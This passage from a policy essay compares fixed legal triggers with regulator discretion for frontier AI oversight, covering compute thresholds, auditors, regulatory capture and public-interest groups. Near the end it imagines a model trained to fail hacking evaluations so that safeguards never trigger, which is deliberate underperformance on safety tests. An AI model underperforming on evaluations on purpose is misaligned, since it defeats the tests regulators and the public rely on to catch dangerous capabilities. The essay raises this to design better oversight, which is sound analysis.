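Suppose a bank has slightly too little capital for the newer project. A regulator with discretion can supply the missing capital with public money. If the newer project is worth $6 million more than the ordinary one, and each dollar of public money costs society an extra 30 cents, the regulator does better by filling any gap of up to $20 million. But a bank $15 million short then earns as much as one with just enough capital. Managers who expect this put less effort into avoiding a shortfall, so more banks fall short.

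Freixas and Parigi find that discretion leads to better decisions once a bank is in trouble, while mandatory limits make managers work harder to stay out of trouble. They favour mandatory limits unless public money is cheap to raise and managers' effort hardly responds to incentives.

An AI regulator would seldom hand out public money, but it could forgive a shortfall by approving a finished model with weak safeguards. Developers who expect this will spend less on safeguards beforehand, as in the example where safeguards cost more to add later. The earlier loss comparison assumes that the right strictness for each model doesn't depend on what developers expect, so a regulator with no bias or error loses nothing. If the right strictness does depend on their expectations, even a regulator that judges finished models perfectly can lead developers to build worse ones.

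*Regulation, Supervision, and Bank Risk-Taking* (Repullo, 2025) is more favourable to discretion. In its model, the supervisor collects information that it couldn't prove to an outsider and may close a bank early because of it, so banks take less risk. Repullo's supervisor uses its discretion to shut a bank down, while Freixas and Parigi's regulator uses it to rescue one. Together, the two models support giving a regulator more freedom to be strict than to be lenient.

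The United States has had fixed limits for weak banks since 1991, under a system called prompt corrective action. The law sorts banks into five categories by their capital and imposes tighter restrictions on the bottom three, partly to stop supervisors from being too patient. The system did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis. Freixas and Parigi point out that the crisis mainly involved financial firms the system didn't cover, and that it wasn't designed for many failures at once. An AI law would have a similar gap if a company could build dangerous models but fall outside the law's definition of a developer.

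### What the averages hide

At a bias of 0.2, a minimum strictness of 0.2 reduced the average loss from 0.040 to 0.029, but all of that improvement came from models whose right strictness was below 0.4. A low minimum doesn't change how the regulator treats the most dangerous models. A model that ought to be banned, with a right strictness of 1, gets 0.8 with or without the minimum, because 0.8 is already above it.

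Suppose errors count a hundred times as much for the most dangerous tenth of models, those whose right strictness is above 0.9. The best fixed requirement then rises from 0.5 to about 0.91, with an average loss of 0.28. A regulator with a bias of 0.2 and free discretion now loses 0.44, so it does worse than the fixed requirement, where before it did better. The bias at which the two break even falls from 0.29 to 0.16. But a requirement of 0.91 for every model would come close to banning models that are mostly harmless. Few legislatures would accept that, so a reliable way of separating the dangerous tenth from the rest becomes more valuable.

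A legislature might also have no idea how common dangerous models are, in which case it can't calculate an average loss. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, look for limits on discretion that keep the worst-case loss low. For a bias b of up to 0.5, no fixed limit can reduce that loss below b², which free discretion already achieves. A minimum therefore lowers the average loss but not the worst-case loss.

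Random limits can improve the guarantee. In one of their examples, restated here for a regulator that is too lax by 0.5, the law fixes strictness at 0.75 for one model in three, chosen at random, and the regulator decides for the others. For any given model, the loss averaged over this lottery is at most 0.1875, compared with 0.25 under the best arrangement without a lottery. The lottery would also make capture less attractive, because a developer wouldn't know whether the regulator would decide its case. But it would be hard to defend in court, because two identical models could be treated very differently purely by chance.

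The squared losses also don't show whether mistakes happen together. Suppose a regulator examines twenty models that should all be stopped and has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving each one. It approves one on average. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 64 percent chance of at least one wrong approval, but only about a 1 in 400 chance of five or more. Now suppose the same twenty models face a trigger whose metric has a 5 percent chance of failing completely. The trigger also lets one model through on average, but it has a 5 percent chance of letting all twenty through and otherwise stops them all.

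Which failure is worse depends on the harm. The metric fails less often, so it is safer when a single release could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Independent mistakes are safer when a country can cope with one bad release but not with twenty.

A fixed trigger is more likely than a regulator to fail in the same way across the whole industry, because one technique for lowering the measured value can spread to every developer. A regulator that examines each model separately might make more varied mistakes, but not if it applies one borrowed test to every model or shares the industry's outlook. A regulator that depends on developers therefore loses part of the protection that case-by-case judgment would otherwise give.

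### Noticing a failure and reversing it

The total harm from a failure also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a gamed trigger does 3 units of harm a month, outsiders notice after 3 months, and the legislature takes another 24 months to change the law. The total is 81 units. Suppose a captured regulator does only 2 units a month, but nobody notices for 48 months, and replacing its leaders takes another 6. The total is 108 units, despite the lower monthly harm. If the legislature took 36 months instead of 24, the trigger would do more harm, with a total of 117.

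Armstrong mentions that a principal can dismiss an agent who repeatedly makes odd decisions, but an AI regulator would make too few decisions for a pattern to show quickly. Gaming of a public threshold is usually easier to notice than capture, unless the trigger uses a test score that only the developer can check. Gaming of that score could stay hidden as long as capture, and once it was found, the legislature would still have to change the law.

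Changing the law may be the slowest step. Gould and Van Loo (2025) argue that Congress generally finds it hard to adjust or strengthen laws about future risks after passing them. They recommend that Congress include automatic triggers that update the law, and set strong minimum requirements that agencies can raise but not lower, to guard against capture and inaction. In the example, if a faithful agency could respond to the gaming in 4 months by raising the requirement itself, the harm from the gamed trigger would fall from 81 to 21. A captured agency probably wouldn't use that power, but it couldn't lower the requirement below the minimum.

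The agency could not lower a minimum that turned out to be too high; only Congress could. But the mistake would at least be easy to discover, because a developer whose harmless model faces heavy requirements has a strong reason to complain and produce evidence. Once the law changes, the developer can release the model. When a requirement is too low, the developer has no reason to complain, and tightening the requirement later may not undo the harm.

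## Designs that combine triggers with judgment

A law can combine fixed rules with a regulator's judgment by setting a minimum that the regulator may exceed. Lawmakers, companies and scholars have suggested several other designs, and one law could use more than one.

| Design | What happens automatically | What somebody judges |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for scrutiny | Crossing a line brings a model under the law | Whether to exempt it, or to add a model below the line |
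| Minimum with waivers | Every covered model gets basic safeguards | Whether to demand more, or to grant a waiver |
| Several metrics | Safeguards rise as the measurements rise | Whether a developer has dodged the measurements |
| Separate testers | Bad results go to the enforcing agency | What the agency does about them |
| Outside auditors | An audit takes place by a fixed date | What the auditor concludes |
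| Public-interest groups | The groups receive the regulator's file | Whether to challenge a decision |

### Lines that open an investigation

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute to determine whether the developer or the European Commission has to argue its case first. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model crosses the threshold, or once it knows that the model will. The duties for models with systemic risk then apply unless the developer persuades the Commission that its model is an exception. For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to justify imposing those duties. It can designate such a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

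The criteria in an annex to the EU AI Act, *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), include a model's parameters, data, training compute, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The European Commission considers that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents, though it describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

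A trigger of this kind limits gaming because firms with harmless products gain less by getting under the line. In the earlier example, a licence cost 8 and a firm could take a point off its score for 0.5, so gaming saved money for any product scoring up to 116. If crossing the line instead opens a review costing 2, and only firms with dangerous products then have to pay the other 6, gaming saves money up to a score of 104 for harmless products but still up to 116 for dangerous ones. The firms that game the trigger are then mostly those with dangerous products. If the regulator can also designate products below the line, and finds half of the dangerous ones, getting under the line saves their makers only 4 on average, so gaming is worthwhile only up to a score of 108.

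The weak point of this design is its reliance on what the Commission can find out. A developer below the compute threshold has no duty to notify anyone, so the Commission needs some other way to learn that a small model is dangerous. The criteria also compare a model with the most advanced ones, so a less capable model with one dangerous skill might not qualify. Above the threshold, most of the evidence for an exemption comes from the developer requesting it. As developers learn to do more with less compute, a growing share of dangerous models will fall below the threshold, and covering them will depend on the Commission's judgment unless it lowers the threshold, which the Act lets it do without new legislation.

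It is too early to tell how the Commission will use these powers, including whether it will accept weak rebuttals or hesitate to designate. It began enforcing the rules only four months ago, on August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would leave the final decision to judges. Its blueprint uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to help identify a handful of well-resourced developers. If standards and reviews fail to prevent a serious threat, the government can ask a court to halt a system's development, internal use or release. Developers can't offer jobs to judges as easily as to officials, but judges will know even less about the model than officials do.

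### Minimums that officials can waive only in public

A fixed minimum reduces the average harm from a lax regulator, but somebody has to decide who may go above it and whether anyone may go below it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants federal law to be a floor that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and quotes Amodei as saying that compliance with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from being sued for carelessness.

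Requiring a developer to satisfy every state where it sells and holding it liable for accidents both make capture less rewarding. The mortgage lender Countrywide could switch supervisors by changing its legal form. An AI developer under the multi-state requirement would gain little by winning over the most lenient state, because the strictest would still bind it. Liability gives the developer a reason to exceed a minimum that is too low, at least for accidents it could afford to pay for. However, the multi-state requirement could let one hostile state hold up a model for the whole country.

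Minimum requirements with no exceptions will sometimes burden a harmless model, such as a large weather-forecasting model that crosses a compute threshold. The law can let officials grant waivers if they publish their reasons. A captured official can still grant a bad waiver, but has to defend it in public, where rival experts can read the reasons. Publishing the reasons works less well when they rest on confidential tests, because the official may have to redact them as heavily as Anthropic redacted METR's report.

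Officials should probably have to give reasons for being strict as well. In August, ARI (2026) described the Trump administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is accurate, nobody outside the administration could tell whether the blocked models were dangerous, and developers couldn't know what to fix.

Bank regulators have an option between following a binding number and making an unexplained decision. When a standard indicator shows credit growing unusually fast relative to the economy, they consider whether to make banks hold more capital. They can decline, but they must publicly address the indicator. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes the same "guided discretion" for AI, using an index of how fast the leading developers' systems are advancing.

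### Several measurements instead of one

The index is part of a larger scheme modelled on bank capital rules, for models that developers use inside their own companies. Mehta would make safeguards such as network isolation, restrictions on tools, and audits grow with a model's risk, as a bank's capital grows with the risk of its loans. The main measure multiplies the model's effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach into other systems:

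compute-at-risk = compute × autonomy × reach.

A model with 10^26 operations, an autonomy factor of 0.8 and a reach factor of 0.5 scores 4 × 10^25, the product of the three. If its developer argues the factors down to 0.4 and 0.25, the score falls to 10^25 with no change to the model. German banks similarly lowered their estimates of default. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank can't use its own models to lower its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the figure from a standard method. Mehta proposes a similar floor, with published tables for assigning the factors. A 72.5 percent floor would keep the developer's score at or above 2.9 × 10^25.

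A second measure counts the hours that experts spend trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. Mehta provisionally assigns a weight of 1 to full access to the model's internals and 0.2 to ordinary outside use. Suppose the company's own staff get an independence weight of 0.2 and outsiders get 1. A thousand hours by staff with full access would then count as 200, as would a thousand hours by outsiders who can only type in questions. A thousand hours by outsiders with full access would count as 1,000, so the developer has a reason to give outsiders that access. A third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

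Mehta averages measurements over a recent period, from weeks to a few quarters, so that a developer can't do well by looking safe for one day. If a score has been 100 for three months and a developer gets it down to 60 in the fourth, the four-month average is still 90. The average also responds slowly when danger rises. A jump from 100 to 200 in the fourth month would raise the average only to 125, so Mehta adds a trigger that tightens controls at once when a model crosses a line on a dangerous-capability test.

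In the main measure, Mehta defines autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, which seems mistaken. If every developer's systems became twice as autonomous, no developer's factor would change, although the danger might have grown a great deal. Mehta does present the measures as something to test in a pilot, and concedes that a critic could see them as estimates based on other estimates that give false assurance.

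A law's effect depends on how it combines its metrics as well as which ones it uses. The American chip limits of October 2022 applied only to chips that exceeded both of two thresholds, so Nvidia avoided them by bringing a chip below one. If exceeding either threshold had been enough, Nvidia would have had to slow the chip in both respects. However, an "either" rule also catches more products that are harmless. If each of two metrics independently catches 10 percent of harmless products, a rule that uses either metric catches 19 percent.

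Legislators can also add an anti-avoidance clause. Britain's tax law has had one since 2013. It lets the authorities cancel the benefit of arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as reasonable. Such a clause suits blatant tricks, like splitting one training run between two subsidiaries, but it suits AI less well in general. Most ways of lowering a compute count are also good engineering, so a developer can nearly always offer an honest motive. A clause based on effects would be easier to apply. For example, it could add a large model's training compute to the count of any small model trained to imitate it, whatever the developer intended.

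### Testers who can't punish

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but can't fine a developer or block a release. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) propose a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. Parliament could separate expertise from enforcement by giving that regulator the enforcement powers and leaving the testing to the institute.

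Engineers may speak more freely to testers who can't penalise them. In Leitner and Yilmaz's model, a bank likewise produced more information when its regulator promised to look at only some of it. Politicians who want to punish a company also have less reason to pressure testers who have no legal powers.

Separating testing from enforcement doesn't by itself protect against capture, and it can make matters worse. Suppose testers overlook or bury a dangerous result 10 percent of the time, and enforcers ignore 10 percent of the results they receive. A dangerous model gets through if either body fails, which happens 19 percent of the time. The second body adds protection only if somebody can see that the first reported a danger, or if the second has its own source of information.

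An automatic rule can provide that visibility. Testers would have to report to the regulator, and publicly, any model that crossed a threshold they had announced in advance, but everything else they learned would stay confidential. Developers would then be less candid with the testers about anything close to the threshold, though probably still more open than with a regulator that saw everything.

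The agencies also need to be separate in practice. Mehta would have the Bureau of Industry and Security receive reports from American developers, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation do the technical evaluation. Both belong to the Commerce Department, so the same secretary could pressure both.

### Auditors and evaluators

Private auditors could reduce a government's dependence on developers without requiring it to hire all the experts itself. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe audits in which outsiders with deep access to confidential information check a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. They want audits to cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. An audit's conclusions would lapse automatically when its key assumptions stopped being true, for instance after a major change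 to the model.

They grade audits on four levels. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors get more access and take less on trust, and they recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. A developer determined to mislead its auditor therefore currently has a fair chance of success.

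In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The deadlines followed in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

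The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline even if its auditor had not yet read any files.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants Congress to go further and outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and a slower pace of progress overall. The suggested speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the government might also have power to block training or releases.

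The wait is a mechanical trigger that gives people time for judgment. A developer can't shorten it by lobbying, and an evaluator can use it to finish testing. The rule still has to define "help develop". Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether using a coding agent to improve the training software would count. If it doesn't, a developer could avoid the wait by describing almost any work as routine coding.

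Proposals differ in what happens after a bad finding. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposed evaluator can't block a release, while Anthropic's June 2026 framework would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. The institute adds that most of what OpenAI's scheme needs, including organisations to assess models, doesn't exist yet.

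### Who hires the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and so presumably chooses and pays it. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer, expects to keep the contract for ten years, and thinks a harsh report would create a 50% chance of losing it. A harsh report would then cost the auditor $25 million on average, even without a bribe or a threat.

Lorica cites the credit-rating agencies as a warning. Before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many risky mortgage securities got top grades. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests product safety against independent standards. But manufacturers pay for those tests too, so payment can't be the whole problem. Another difference is that a badly tested appliance soon catches fire and damages the tester's reputation, while an auditor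 who passes a dangerous AI model may look competent for years.

The best evidence on payment comes from an earlier experiment in Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (2013) by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues. The state required certain factories to have their pollution audited, and the factories chose and paid the auditors. Auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors for accuracy. The auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

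The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment mattered by itself. Measuring smoke a second time is also far easier than repeating a judgment about an AI model. But a legislature could copy most of the scheme by charging developers a levy and having an agency assign the auditors. With only a few qualified audit firms, random assignment would help less, since every auditor would expect to audit every developer again.

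Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to observe a cooling-off period when they move to or from the industry. They would put the auditors under a body like the one that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal, with power to withdraw accreditation. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could carry out the audits, so they have an interest in the market they want to create, though they may still be right about how to run it.

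### Too much regulation or too little

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses making small custom models can't. This is Stigler's argument that industries use regulation to keep out newcomers. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual sales and 20 percent for one with $50 million.

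A revenue test like California's would address much of this. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions having been accused of regulatory capture before. Anthropic might benefit from its own proposals, which is a good reason for someone else to draft the law, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard this shows only a motive.

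Dave Karpf makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to Amodei's first essay. In that essay, Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators and cited supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books.

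Amodei's November outline meets the first part of this objection, at least on paper, since it would make evaluators compulsory and might let the government block releases. The accord doesn't meet it at all. METR published a higher estimate of Anthropic's acceleration than the company had, which is some evidence that a monitor without powers can still be useful. But Anthropic had invited METR in, and a company with more to hide might not invite a monitor.

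Penalties aren't enough either. The Gujarat auditors worked under a legal requirement, for a regulator that could close factories, and still produced false reports. A fine can also be too small. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a draft American bill, the Great American AI Act, would have a federal centre license the auditors and fine developers $1 million for each violation, such as failing to report a hazard that an auditor finds. A single fine would hardly affect a developer's decision if reporting the hazard led to the $200 million delay in the earlier example. Critics in the industry object that the audits could expose trade secrets. Members of Congress introduced the draft's section on frontier oversight as the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

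Neither version of the law would do much about salaries. A long cooling-off period would make evaluators less influenced by the hope of a job at the developer, but it would also put off able people who want to keep that option. Paying evaluators close to industry rates from a levy would cost little compared with the revenues involved, though a government might find the salaries embarrassing.

### Outsiders with the regulator's file

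Someone has to watch the regulator, just as auditors watch the developer. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose tripartism for this purpose. Under tripartism, the government gives a public-interest group, such as an environmental charity or a trade union, all the information the regulator has. The group also takes part in the regulator's negotiations with a firm and has the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court.

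In the Laffont–Tirole model, a firm has to pay only the agency to suppress evidence. Under tripartism, it would also have to buy the silence of a public interest group, which may demand a very high price if it depends on its donors' trust. Ayres and Braithwaite want to preserve cooperation between regulators and firms, because a regulator that forgives small faults often gets better compliance than one that prosecutes everything. A group that can see the regulator's file can distinguish forgiveness from favouritism and object only to favouritism.

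Public interest groups can fail as well, since a firm could fund one, or a group could oppose every settlement to please its supporters. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for capture is competition, so that another group can replace one that has been captured. That may be difficult for AI. Karpf describes AI safety as a very small world, and a campaigner who understands frontier models may have friends or job prospects at the companies that make them.

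Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than it was for factories. A file that explains how a model helps design a pathogen is dangerous in itself, and a training method is valuable to rivals. The government could clear a few specialists from each group to read the file in a secure room, with criminal penalties for leaks. The specialists couldn't tell their groups' members what they had read, but they could still go to court, where a judge can examine secret evidence. Mehta's proposal is weaker because it puts civil-society members on a board that oversees the regulator but doesn't give them a right to sue.

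### A model just below the line

In the opening example, a model that was unusually good at breaking into computer networks went on sale on Monday, because its training compute was just under the licence threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose the country now combines several of these designs:

- Above 10^25 operations, a developer must register its model and every test of dangerous abilities before running it.
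- An agency assigns an auditor by lot and pays the fee from a levy.
- If the model solves half of a set of hacking tasks, its release waits 60 days and a minimum set of safeguards applies.
- The regulator can demand more than the minimum, but can waive it only with published reasons.
- A public-interest group can read the file in confidence and sue.

The developer registers its own test, in which the model solved 35 percent of the tasks with a plain prompt. The auditor spends a month giving the model better tools, and the model then solves 65 percent. The wait starts that day, without any official having to decide, and the compute count no longer matters.

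The developer objects that the tasks resemble exercises in the training data, so the score exaggerates the model's skill. The objection is reasonable, and no formula could settle it. The regulator asks the government's testing institute for new tasks, and the model solves 55 percent of them. The regulator then allows a general release with the hacking abilities restricted, and gives full access only to security firms whose identities the developer has checked.

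A captured regulator would find it awkward to waive the safeguards with scores of 65 and 55 on file and a group ready to sue, so it would do better to let the 60 days run out without deciding. The law therefore needs a default for when the regulator makes no decision. If the default is unrestricted release, a friendly regulator can approve the model by doing nothing, while a default of no release lets a hostile one punish the developer in the same way. A compromise is to let the model go on sale after 60 days with the minimum safeguards, but to require an explicit decision for very high scores and let the developer ask a court to set a deadline for it.

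The developer can still game the test. If it has trained the model to fail tasks of this kind, the auditor might get only 45 percent, and the wait would never start. The regulator can still act on suspicion, but it needs grounds for it, such as a warning from an employee or a surprising result from the institute.

Someone is more likely to raise the alarm if the checks differ from one another. Suppose the developer would miss or conceal the danger 40 percent of the time, the auditor would miss it 30 percent of the time, and the institute 50 percent. If they fail independently, all three fail only 6 percent of the time. If they all use tasks that the developer helped write, they may fail together, and the rate at which all three fail could be as high as the auditor's 30 percent. The country would then gain more from paying the institute to invent its own tasks than from adding a fourth body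 that used the same ones.
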